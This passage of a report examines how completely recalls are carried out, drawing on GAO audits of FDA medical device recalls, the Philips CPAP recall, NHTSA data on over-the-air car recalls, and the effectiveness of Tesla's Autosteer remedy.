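Most of this is advice. Even the effectiveness checks are compulsory only in recalls that the agency itself mandates.

### The 2025 audit

GAO's second audit covers 3,934 recalls that companies started in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The manufacturer found the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA in nearly all the rest. The FDA did not mandate any of the recalls. By the time of the audit, 62% were ongoing, the FDA had terminated 36%, and 2% were complete but the FDA had not yet acted on them.

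Many of the open recalls were recent, but 880 of them, more than a third, dated from fiscal 2020 to 2022 and had been running for at least two years when the period ended. The FDA had terminated only 98 of the 350 class I recalls. Those 98 took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years. The average for all 350 will be longer, because the slowest recalls were still open.

The FDA missed its three-month goal in 74% of the recalls it terminated, compared with 51% for recalls from 2005 to 2009. The 74% figure is generous to the FDA because GAO allowed it 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months.

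An open recall may involve thousands of unrepaired ventilators or only paperwork on devices that the company corrected a year ago, so these delays do not show that the devices are still dangerous. Industry groups complained to GAO that in the second case, patients may avoid a device that is now safe and choose a less helpful treatment.

FDA officials said that staff often skip in-person audit checks and reviews of companies' progress reports because they put their limited time into the early stages of a recall and into class I cases. The agency had started to hire three more people and had contracted for a fourth, but the 2025 federal hiring freeze stopped the hiring and the contract was canceled. When staff skip these steps, the FDA depends on the manufacturer's word that a recall is complete, much as NHTSA depends on carmakers' repair counts.

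FDA officials also described disputes over what the remedy should be. In one case, a manufacturer proposed changing the instructions for a device that the FDA thought should come off the market. The company agreed to remove it after emails and several teleconferences. GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, assess whether the FDA needs the power to impose its recommendations. The department said it would consider this.

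### The Philips breathing machines

Estimates of a recall's progress can differ widely, as the recall of Philips breathing machines shows. On June 14, 2021, Philips Respironics, a US subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, recalled ventilators and CPAP and BiPAP machines, which people with sleep apnea use at night to keep their airways open. The machines contained noise-reducing foam that could break down, and users could then inhale pieces of it or the chemicals it gave off. The FDA classified the recall as class I.

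The number of recalled machines is uncertain. The FDA puts it at 15 million worldwide, while MassDevice's *There are 5.5 million recalled CPAPs and other devices* gives a much lower figure. One possible reason for the gap is that the FDA's figure includes old machines that people had already stopped using.

Philips announced in September 2021 that it intended to finish the repairs and replacements in about 12 months. Patients had to register with the company to get a new machine. By March 2022, nine months into the recall, they had registered 2.6 million devices in the United States, and Philips had shipped more than 650,000 replacements there, according to MedTech Dive, or about one for every four registered devices.

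Philips said at the time that it had reached "the vast majority" of the machines in use in the country, but the FDA estimated that only half of the people with recalled devices had registered (Drugwatch, 2022). On March 10, 2022, the FDA ordered Philips to notify all users, suppliers and doctors, saying that a "significant portion" of patients were probably unaware of the risk. The order did not mandate the recall itself, so GAO still counts it as voluntary.

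In May 2022 the FDA proposed to order Philips to submit a plan for repairs, replacements or refunds for devices made after November 2015. The FDA's device centre had not used this power in the previous ten years. In April 2024, almost three years after the recall began, the agency got similar terms through a consent decree, a settlement that a federal court enforces.

Philips' website also gave a wrong count of replacements until April 14, 2023. It listed 2,460,000 "new replacement devices and repair kits", but the FDA pointed out that this included kits Philips had sent to its own repair centres. Considerably fewer machines had gone to consumers.

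Some remedies were themselves faulty. Philips assigned wrong or duplicate serial numbers to some of the reworked CPAP and BiPAP machines, which could cause a machine to run on the wrong prescription settings or deliver no therapy. In some reworked ventilators, the new silicone foam could come loose and block the air inlet. A count of replaced or reworked units would include all of these machines as successes.

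Philips' *Voluntary Recall Information* reports that by January 6, 2026, the company had remediated 2.683 million US patients out of 2.691 million "actionable" registrations, or 99.7%. This percentage is a poor measure of how many patients the recall reached, because actionable registrations are those with all the information Philips needs to send a remedy. They exclude people whose registrations were incomplete and people who never registered. If the FDA was right in 2022 that 2.6 million registrations were only half of the total, then about 5.2 million people in the United States had a recalled machine, and Philips had remediated about 52% of them. This estimate is rough, because some of the others had probably thrown their machine away or bought one from a competitor.

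The numerator also includes patients who took a payment instead of a machine and patients whose replacement Philips shipped to an equipment supplier rather than to their home.

The decree gives Philips a reason to finish, because the company cannot resume normal US sales of new sleep and breathing machines until it meets the decree's manufacturing standards and completes the remediation plan. The FDA says Philips must also try several times to contact patients and suppliers. Even so, Philips (2026) reported in May 2026 that ventilator remediation was still under way, nearly five years after the recall began.

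Philips and its critics disagree about how much harm the foam did. The company now says, based on tests by five independent laboratories, that its sleep machines are not expected to cause appreciable harm to patients. Tests on the ventilators continue. GAO notes that the FDA had received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the CPAP machine, but such a report does not establish that the device caused the death.

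If Philips is right, the slow remedy may have been more dangerous for some patients than the foam. Doctors warned the FDA that stopping treatment without a substitute was also risky, and the agency listed CPAP and BiPAP machines as being in shortage from September 2021 to July 2023. Philips could not have replaced millions of machines quickly even if every owner had registered on the first day.

### Software corrections

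A software fix avoids the shortage, because the company can copy it at almost no cost. Software causes a steady share of device recalls. It accounted for 181 (12%) of the 1,456 recalls in GAO's data for 2008 and 2009, but only one of the 58 class I recalls. An FDA analysis of recalls from 2003 to 2012, summarised in ECRI's *CDRH Report* (2014), ranked software among the most frequent causes. In Andress's review of 118 class I recalls from 2016 to 2018, the root causes included faulty software design and faulty changes to software. In May 2024 the FDA announced a class I recall of Philips ventilators over a possible power failure related to software.

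For devices that do not update themselves, a software correction is handled like a mechanical one. The company writes to the hospital, clinic or owner, and either someone there or a visiting technician installs the new version. The customer then confirms the installation, and the company adds it to the number of corrected units it reports to the FDA. The FDA tells companies to ask, as part of their effectiveness checks, whether the customer reprogrammed the device or upgraded its software on the spot. If the new software is not ready when the notice goes out, the FDA's manual suggests two rounds of audit checks, the first to confirm that customers know about the problem and the second to confirm that they have installed the fix.

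Each of these steps can fail, as a 2009 recall of automated external defibrillators shows. Some of these machines, which are kept in public buildings to restart a heart with a shock, could not deliver enough energy because of battery problems. The company told users to replace the batteries and update the software. FDA investigators contacted 67 users and recorded problems with 35 of them (52%), mostly because the user had not received the notice or had not followed it. In 29 of the 35 cases the investigator stepped in, for example by passing on the notice or telling the user how to get the software. The sample is small and GAO does not separate the batteries from the software, but as in car recalls, the main obstacle was probably that owners didn't know about the remedy or didn't act on it.

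An update that installs itself would remove that bottleneck, but GAO's audits give no separate completion figures for devices that update over a network. The audits also show why the FDA finds software harder to oversee than drugs. A product such as an insulin pump may combine hardware and software, and a recall may concern only one of them. FDA officials told GAO that frequent improvements to devices add to the difficulty. The agency can identify an affected drug by its batch, but for software it also needs to know which version each device is running.

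Devices that use AI fall under the same recall rules, but neither GAO audit covers them separately. The 2025 audit sorts recalls by class and medical specialty, so a program that looks for tumours in scans would probably appear in the same category as the scanners. GAO's figures don't show whether companies recall AI devices more often or correct them more completely than other devices. Calculating a completion rate for AI devices would require the FDA to record which recalled products use AI and to publish the number of units corrected.

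## Manufacturers' filings: completion of over-the-air recalls

Carmakers' filings give separate completion figures for over-the-air recalls, which the device audits do not. Manufacturers must send NHTSA the same quarterly counts whether they fix recalled cars in a workshop or over the air. In Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars over their driver-assistance software, 98.4% had the remedy by the fifth quarterly report. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) puts the average for major manufacturers at 61% by that point. Other over-the-air recalls have had lower completion rates. In two of Ford's, about a quarter or more of the cars still lacked the remedy after several months.

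### From filing to installation

An over-the-air (OTA) recall starts with the same paperwork as any other recall, but the car downloads the remedy instead of going to a mechanic. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) dates the first widely recognised OTA recall to 2014, when Tesla used one to deal with voltage fluctuations that could start fires.

The owner letter matters much less in an over-the-air recall than in a workshop recall, where it is often the only thing that gets the owner to a dealer. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company decided to recall two million cars on December 5, 2023, and began loading the corrected software into new cars on the production line two days later. It filed the report on December 12 and expected to start updating customers' cars on or shortly after that day. The owner letters were due two months later,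 on February 10, 2024.

Manufacturers sometimes release the remedy before they decide on a recall. Rivian, a maker of electric trucks and SUVs, opened an investigation in May 2025 after a low-speed crash involving its driver-assistance feature, and released a software fix on June 3. It decided on August 29, 87 days later, that the fix was a safety matter and required a recall. By the time it filed the report, more than 99% of the vehicles already had the new software (Rivian, 2025). On April 11, 2026, Tesla began sending a fix to about 219,000 cars whose rearview camera image could fail, and it had repaired 99.92% of them well before the recall letters were due on July 3 (*Tesla Backup Cameras Repaired Before Recall Announced*, 2026). Such recalls put the repair on the public record but lead to hardly any further repairs.

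The Tesla camera recall covered cars running one software version, 2026.8.6. If that version introduced the fault, which seems likely, Tesla delivered both the defect and the later fix by over-the-air update.

Old hardware is one of several things that can stop an update from reaching a car. According to Tesla's page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* (2023), the first update went only to cars with an in-cabin camera and version 3.0 or 4.0 of the Autopilot computer. Tesla promised the other cars a version "at a later date". A company with a dozen model years on the road may therefore need several remedies for one recall, and the oldest cars are likely to get theirs last.

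Owners can also delay an update. Tesla tells them that they need no service appointment and can install the software "at their convenience". Later updates make up for some of the delay because they also contain the fix, and Tesla counts a car as remedied if it runs the recall version or any later one. An owner who ignores the recall update but installs another a few months later, perhaps for a new feature, still gets the fix, whereas an owner who misses a workshop repair has to make a separate trip for it.

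A car can't download an update if it has no mobile signal or Wi-Fi, is in storage with a flat battery, or is in a scrapyard. These cars probably look much alike to the manufacturer, as vehicles that have not connected and whose last known software is out of date. It may not know which of them will return to the road and which no longer exist.

A software remedy needs no parts, but someone still has to write and test it. In 2024 Ford recalled 391 vehicles (recall 24V801) because the rearview camera image might not appear. NHTSA's *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025) lists the recall as still without a remedy 122 days after Ford filed its report. Owner notification began on March 28, 2025.

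### NHTSA's counts by manufacturer

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives the number of vehicles in recalls that light-vehicle manufacturers remedied partly or wholly over the air:

| Manufacturer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 11,728 | 3,738,144 | 2,569,151 | 5,098,363 | 679,242 |
| Ford | 0 | 128,552 | 6,769 | 391 | 2,365,332 |
| General Motors | 312,469 | 1,078,843 | 60,154 | 471,140 | 147,444 |
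| Mercedes-Benz | 1,636,688 | 242,722 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,033,433 | 0 |
| Volvo | 0 | 0 | 27,457 | 17,409 | 837,771 |
| All others | 3,620 | 37,865 | 17,894 | 168,892 | 375,098 |
| Total | 1,964,505 | 5,226,126 | 2,681,425 | 6,789,628 | 4,404,887 |

The five years total about 21.1 million vehicles, or 14% of the 153 million in all US vehicle recalls over the period. The 21.1 million counts a vehicle once for each recall. The 2020 total was only 337,592 vehicles, nearly all of them FCA's.

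Tesla made up 57% of the five-year total, but its share fell from 75% in 2024 to 15% in 2025, when Ford had more than half. Fourteen manufacturers had at least one OTA recall in 2025, up from five in 2021 (Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, General Motors, Polestar and Jaguar Land Rover). The yearly totals vary too much to show much of a trend, because a single recall can dominate them. Recall 23V838 made up 76% of the industry's 2023 figure, and FCA's entire 2024 figure comes from one recall of Jeeps and other models.

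The numbers in this table are the sizes of the recalls, although NHTSA's heading misleadingly describes the vehicles as "remedied" by OTA updates. Ford's figure for 2024 is 391, the full size of recall 24V801, but NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V801* (2025) shows that Ford had remedied only 274 of those vehicles by October 2025. The table also includes recalls in which dealers did some of the work. It counts vehicles whose owners had, or might have had, the option of an OTA fix.

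Many software faults still need a workshop visit. Auto Remarketing, citing the Recall Masters study of 2025, reports that manufacturers recalled almost 8.2 million vehicles that year in 119 campaigns over rearview cameras, driver-assistance systems, instrument clusters and similar equipment. Even if that group included every vehicle in NHTSA's 2025 count of OTA recalls, about 3.8 million others would have needed a different remedy. Recall Masters warned against treating OTA updates as a cure-all.

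### Tesla's recall 23V838

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because drivers could misuse Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot driver-assistance package. Whether the update removed that hazard is a separate question, and the subject of an inquiry, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The completion record alone is one of the most detailed for any large OTA recall. These are the eight quarterly totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), with the rates and remainders calculated from them:

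| Report | Quarter | Cars remedied | Completion rate | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| 2 | Q2 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| 3 | Q3 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| 4 | Q4 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| 5 | Q1 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98.4% | 32,371 |
| 6 | Q2 2025 | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 |
| 7 | Q3 2025 | 2,005,634 | 98.7% | 25,586 |
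| 8 | Q4 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Nine in ten cars had the update by the end of March 2024, less than four months after Tesla began sending it. About 160,000 more received it over the next two quarters. Some of these were probably the cars with older computers that had to wait for their own version, though Tesla does not break its totals down by hardware. The number of newly updated cars then fell every quarter, to 1,858 in the last one. At that pace, Tesla would need more than three years to reach the remaining 23,728.

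The recall also covered cars from as far back as the 2012 model year, but their age seems to have barely reduced its completion rate. The average fifth-quarter rate for recalls from 2018 to 2022 was 84.1% when no vehicle was more than three years old, and well below that when older vehicles were included. Tesla's recall exceeded even the 84.1% average. Tesla's sales grew so much over the decade that most of the recalled cars must have been much newer than 2012, which will have helped. But one of the main reasons old cars go unrepaired is that the manufacturer has lost track of the owner, and this matters much less when the company can send the remedy directly to the car.

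The remaining gap may be smaller than 23,728, because Tesla seems not to deduct cars that are unreachable, scrapped, stolen or exported. It recorded no such cars in any of the eight reports, though it is hard to believe that none of two million cars, some eleven years old, had left US roads. Tesla also entered zeros in its reports on six other recalls, including a 2020 recall it was still reporting on in January 2026.

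FCA's filings give a rough idea of how much this could matter. In its 2024 rearview camera recall, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V436* (2026), FCA had marked 11,565 of 1,033,433 vehicles, or 1.1%, as scrapped, stolen or exported by the seventh report. The same share of Tesla's two million would be about 22,700 cars, nearly the whole gap of 23,728. This inference probably overestimates the effect, because some of those Teslas would have received the update before they left the road. If 10,000 of the 23,728 had been scrapped, stolen or exported without the update, NHTSA's formula would give 2,007,492 ÷ 2,021,220, or 99.3%.

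The latest report for recall 23V838 is the eighth quarterly report, filed on January 28, 2026. Later reports are annual. For a smaller Tesla recall, 23V385, Tesla filed the eighth quarterly report in July 2025 and the first annual report in July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). On the same schedule, the next completion figure for 23V838 should appear in early 2027. It could be noticeably higher, since Tesla had repaired 105 of the 137 cars in recall 23V385 by the eighth quarterly report and all 137 a year later.

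### Over-the-air and workshop recalls at one company

Tesla runs both over-the-air (OTA) and workshop recalls, so the two can be compared within one manufacturer. Besides 23V838, two large recalls had an OTA remedy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) covers cars that might not detect an unlatched hood, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V862* (2026) covers cars whose doors could unlock in a crash. Two others needed a workshop visit. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) covers cars whose seat belts might detach from their anchors, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026) covers cars with the wrong driver's air bag.

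| Recall | Remedy | Cars | First report | Fifth report | Eighth report | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23V838, Autosteer | OTA | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 23,728 |
| 24V554, hood | OTA | 1,849,638 | 89.9% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 13,006 |
| 23V862, doors | OTA | 120,423 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 745 |
| 23V488, seat belts | Workshop | 15,869 | 25.0% | 78.6% | 87.4% | 2,004 |
| 23V743, air bags | Workshop | 194 | 38.7% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 47 |

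At the eighth report, completion rates are 11 to 24 percentage points higher for the OTA recalls than for the workshop recalls. OTA recalls get a head start of a few weeks, which makes little difference after two years but exaggerates the gap in the first-report column. Owner notification for the hood recall began on September 22, 2024, and nearly 90% of the cars had the fix when the quarter covered by the first report ended eight days later. The workshop recall for seat belts had 18 days between the first letters and the end of its first quarter, but its repairs could hardly begin before the letters went out.

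The comparison is still only suggestive. The OTA recalls are much larger than the workshop ones, and 194 cars are too few for a reliable percentage. The cars may also differ in age, and owners may feel differently about a seat belt than about a hood sensor. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls at all, partly because some have to wait for parts. But avoiding that wait is one advantage of OTA delivery, so a comparison that adjusted for it would leave out part of the benefit.

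A larger set of Tesla recalls shows the same pattern. NHTSA lists twelve that reached the eighth report in 2025. The five software recalls had completion rates of 96.5% to 99.7%, and the other seven had rates of 69.4% to 88.7%. The twelve listed for 2024 split similarly, with six at 97.4% or above and six at 87.1% or below. The lists don't give the type of remedy, so the 2024 split is consistent with the OTA explanation but doesn't confirm it. Still, none of the 24 recalls falls between 88.7% and 96.5%, which would be odd if completion depended on a mixture of small influences.

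Recall size does not explain the split. One low-scoring recall in the 2024 list covered 356,309 cars and reached 66.0% completion, while a recall of 26,681 cars reached 99.9%. The age of the cars, which the lists don't give, could explain part of it.

Recalls for loss of power steering assistance show a similar contrast. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) covers 376,241 Teslas, 99.8% of which had the remedy by the first report. An earlier recall of 14,113 Teslas for reduced or lost steering assistance had reached 92.0% completion by its third annual report, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 20V062* (2026). Neither report names the remedy, but the larger recall was probably done over the air, because workshops could hardly have repaired 375,000 cars so quickly.

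A recall with a higher completion rate can still leave more cars unrepaired. The Autosteer recall reached 98.8% but left almost twelve times as many cars without the remedy as the seat belt recall, which reached 87.4%. When a company has sold millions of connected cars, one software fault can affect all of them at once, so even a small unrepaired percentage is a large number of cars.

### Other manufacturers

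Rivian's record is much like Tesla's. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) shows that 24,107 of the 24,214 vehicles in the driver-assistance recall, or 99.6%, had been remedied by the first report. By the third report the figure was 24,150, one more than in the second. The remaining 64 vehicles may never get the update, an example of the small remainder that OTA recalls leave. A Rivian headlight recall was under 5% complete at the first report and 65% complete at the third, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V085* (2026). That report does not name the remedy either.

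Among older carmakers, Volvo appears to have matched Tesla's completion rate for OTA recalls, while General Motors and Jaguar Land Rover were a few points behind. NHTSA's 2025 list of eighth-quarter completion rates does not mark OTA recalls, but in three cases the size of a recall is identical to the manufacturer's entire OTA count for 2023. If these are the OTA recalls, Volvo reached 99.5% of 27,457 vehicles, General Motors 95.4% of 60,154, and Jaguar Land Rover 94.3% of 6,422.

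FCA's camera recall, which covered just over a million vehicles, mostly from the 2021 to 2023 model years, had a lower completion rate than Tesla's. According to *Recall 24V436000*, a copy of NHTSA's summary, dealers could update the radio software or the vehicle could receive the update over the air. FCA had remedied 71.1% of the vehicles at the first report, 88.5% at the fifth and 90.7% at the seventh. Unlike Tesla's rates, these exclude scrapped, stolen and exported vehicles, so the gap is if anything slightly larger than it appears.

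FCA also provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. At the end of 2024 it recalled 79,365 newer Jeeps whose rearview camera image might not appear, the same symptom as in the larger recall, but this time only dealers could install the new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V944* (2026) allows a comparison report by report:

| Report | OTA or dealer (24V436) | Dealer only (24V944) |
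|---|---|---|
| First | 71.1% | 49.7% |
| Second | 75.1% | 70.8% |
| Third | 82.7% | 79.7% |
| Fourth | 85.8% | 84.9% |

The OTA option put FCA 21 percentage points ahead of the dealer-only recall at the start, but the lead had almost gone after a year. The dealer-only recall covered newer vehicles, whose owners still go to dealers for servicing, so the OTA option may have helped a little more than the final figures show. Its effect was still much smaller than at Tesla. It mainly got the fix to similar owners sooner, which is useful when the fault is a safety defect.

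Ford's results are the weakest. In recall 24V801, which covered 391 vehicles, Ford had remedied 95 by the first report, 225 by the second and 274 (70%) by the third. Eleven owners could not be reached by post. That recall is too small to prove much, but in 2025 Ford recalled 1,076,138 vehicles because a software error could delay, freeze or blank the rearview camera image. RecallDex's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display* records that Ford offered the update at a dealer or over the air. An undated copy of NHTSA's data, *Rearview camera image may not display*, gives a completion rate of 75.96%.

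The oldest vehicles in that recall were from the 2021 model year, so age does little to explain the shortfall. Ford and FCA each report one total for over-the-air and dealer repairs, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many vehicles were fixed each way or how many could not have received an OTA update. Those numbers would show whether the shortfall comes from the cars or from the owners. If a car has no working connection, or its owner has never agreed to automatic updates, the owner gets a letter and has to take the car to a dealer, as in an ordinary recall. At 75.96% completion, Ford's recall leaves about 259,000 vehicles without the fix, nearly eleven times as many as Tesla's Autosteer recall, which covered almost twice as many vehicles.

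## Crash data and tests: whether installed software fixes removed the hazard

Tesla's Autosteer update has reached 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA. But within five months of its release the agency doubted that it was enough, and on April 25, 2024, it opened a recall query (RQ24009) to assess the remedy. NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the query or published any findings.

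NHTSA did accept another Tesla update, for a power steering fault, and owners' complaints about that fault nearly stopped. That update prevents an electrical failure, while the Autosteer update is meant to get drivers to pay attention.

### The investigation of Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2 the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

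NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, a stage that typically comes before a recall. The agency questioned Tesla and other carmakers, tested cars, and reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before.

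The results are in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators worked from onboard video, data recorders and logs. For 510 more in the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts and had video or logs for only some. They set aside 377 of the 956 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully engaged or the evidence was inconclusive. Another 112 involved Full Self-Driving Beta, a more ambitious Tesla system, or had other causes. The remaining 467 were of three types:

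- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal and killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road, usually while Autosteer was on, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched Autosteer off by accident by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

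NHTSA's statement that foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes is based on the 13 of the first type. The 956 crashes included 29 fatal ones. The agency set aside 15 of the other 16, and the last involved Full Self-Driving Beta.

NHTSA concluded that many of the drivers had stopped paying attention. It could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the front-end crashes. An attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 70 mph a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds, which is normally enough to stop on a dry road. In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer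 that was turning across the road. NHTSA inspected the site and judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for staying engaged, so their driving passed the monitoring system's checks. Drivers who ignore the system's warnings are a different problem, which a company could address by enforcing the warnings it already has.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on where and how the system would operate. When a driver corrected the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought this design discouraged drivers from taking part in driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged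 them to trust the system too much.

### The defect and the five-part remedy

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023. On December 5, Tesla decided on a recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". According to Tesla's recall report, the defect is that the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls may not be enough, in certain circumstances, to prevent drivers from misusing it. The report lists 100% of the recalled cars as having the defect, because it is in the design of the feature.

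Tesla and NHTSA disagree about who is responsible for a driver's inattention. Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is for fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2024). On this view, a driver who looks away is misusing the product. NHTSA considers a design defective if it makes that misuse easy and the company could have foreseen it.

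NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the five parts of the remedy:

1. **Single pull.** Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who overrides Autosteer by accident also turns off the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably. The aim is to prevent mode confusion, in which the driver believes the car is still steering when it isn't.
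2. **Traffic controls.** Away from highways, the car demands more attention from the driver as it approaches traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs.
3. **Start of use.** The car monitors the driver more closely in the moments after Autopilot comes on.
4. **Suspension.** Drivers collect strikes for inattention, and three strikes lead to a "strikeout", in which the car switches Autopilot off. After three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available, the driver loses Autopilot for a week.
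5. **Alerts.** On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings appear in larger type and higher on the center screen.

Most of this adds to the cars' existing monitoring and warnings. Drivers can still turn Autosteer on away from highways, where Tesla did not intend it to work by itself. None of the five parts deals with slippery roads, where the second most common type of crash in NHTSA's review happened. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, said that Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

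### What NHTSA found in updated cars

NHTSA closed EA22002 on the day it opened the recall query. By then it had identified 20 crashes, none with recorded injuries, in cars that already had the update. The crashes included all three types from the earlier investigation.

The agency also ran preliminary tests on updated cars at its Vehicle Research and Test Center. With the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference between cars with and without the update in how driver warnings began. This comparison didn't cover driver suspensions or the car's behaviour when the camera has a clear view. But drivers can cover the camera, and some older Teslas don't have one, so the stricter monitoring may have changed little in those cases.

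On cars that Tesla had already sold, the single-pull setting is off until the owner turns it on in a menu, and the owner can turn it off again at any time. NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The setting is the only one of the five parts aimed directly at accidental overrides. If it is off, the owner's only new protection against the third type of crash is closer monitoring, yet the car still counts as remedied in the completion rate.

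Tesla had also changed part of the remedy within months of releasing it. It adjusted the sensitivity of the closer monitoring at the start of use, and the period over which the car samples the driver's attention. NHTSA doesn't say whether this made the monitoring stricter or looser. A workshop repair normally stays as the mechanic left it, but a company can alter an over-the-air remedy after installing it, and the completion rate would not reflect the change.

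NHTSA's last concern was about two other updates, which Tesla had released separately from the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, in which the tyres lose contact with a wet road, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that force drivers to turn. NHTSA had told Tesla about both problems before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had not treated them as safety defects. If they were safety defects, the recall was incomplete.

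On May 6, 2024, NHTSA sent Tesla 17 questions. It asked how many cars each week had the single-pull setting on and whether Tesla had tested its designs on people. It also asked for any predictions Tesla had made of how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. Failing to answer fully could have cost Tesla up to $27,168 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $136 million.

Tesla sent its first answers on July 1, 2024, but claimed confidentiality for the whole response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). Outsiders can therefore read NHTSA's doubts about the remedy but not Tesla's defence of it. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until August 28 to answer seven of the questions, including those on each part of the remedy. The stated reason was that Tesla had to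 adapt its files to the agency's new upload system.

### What 20 crashes can show

The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of the kinds that NHTSA had investigated. That is a weak finding, since few safety measures prevent every accident. The more useful question is whether such crashes became rarer, and the published counts can't answer it. These are the agency's figures for the three types:

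| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | After the update, to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 9 |
| Loss of grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 6 |
| Accidental override of Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 251 | 216 | 20 |

The 216 crashes in the middle column averaged about 17 a month. The 20 crashes in the last column averaged fewer than five a month over about four and a half months. At first sight, the update cut monthly crashes by almost three-quarters.

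This comparison is unreliable. The 20 crashes are a preliminary count of those NHTSA had heard of and examined by April 2024, and more reports could have arrived later. The count includes only cars that had the update when they crashed, and about a tenth of the cars lacked it at the end of March because Tesla was still sending it out. The separate hydroplaning update may also have prevented some crashes, and the winter and spring weather may have differed from the earlier year's.

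The figure that matters is the number of crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on:

change in risk = (crashes after ÷ miles after) ÷ (crashes before ÷ miles before) − 1

Suppose, with invented mileages, that Autopilot drove 100 million miles a month before the recall. The 17 crashes a month before the recall then make a rate of 17 per 100 million miles. If updated cars drove 50 million miles a month on Autopilot, their 4.5 crashes a month make a rate of 9, and the risk has almost halved. If they drove only 25 million, the rate is 18, and the update has not lowered the risk. NHTSA asked Tesla for the actual mileages, by month before the recall and by week afterwards, with and without the remedy installed. Tesla keeps its answers confidential or has not made them public.

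Even with the mileages, a count of 20 leaves wide uncertainty. If crashes occur independently, it is consistent with a true average of about 12 to 31 over the same period. The breakdown by type is even weaker evidence of whether the update reduced crashes from inattention more than other crashes. The front-end crashes made up 45% of the 20, which matches their share of the 467 crashes before the recall and might suggest that it did not. But their share was only 31% in the year before September 2023, and the difference between 45% and 31% could arise by chance in a sample of 20.

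A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the update from everything else that changed. That requires comparing updated cars with similar cars that had not yet received the update, over the same months. Tesla's rollout happened to create a comparison group, because cars with older Autopilot computers had to wait for their own version. But those cars were older and had different hardware, so their crash rate could differ for other reasons. A company could get a much better answer by sending an update to a random half of the cars a few weeks before the rest. Delaying the fix for the other half is hard to justify if the company is confident that it works, but staged releases already make some owners wait.

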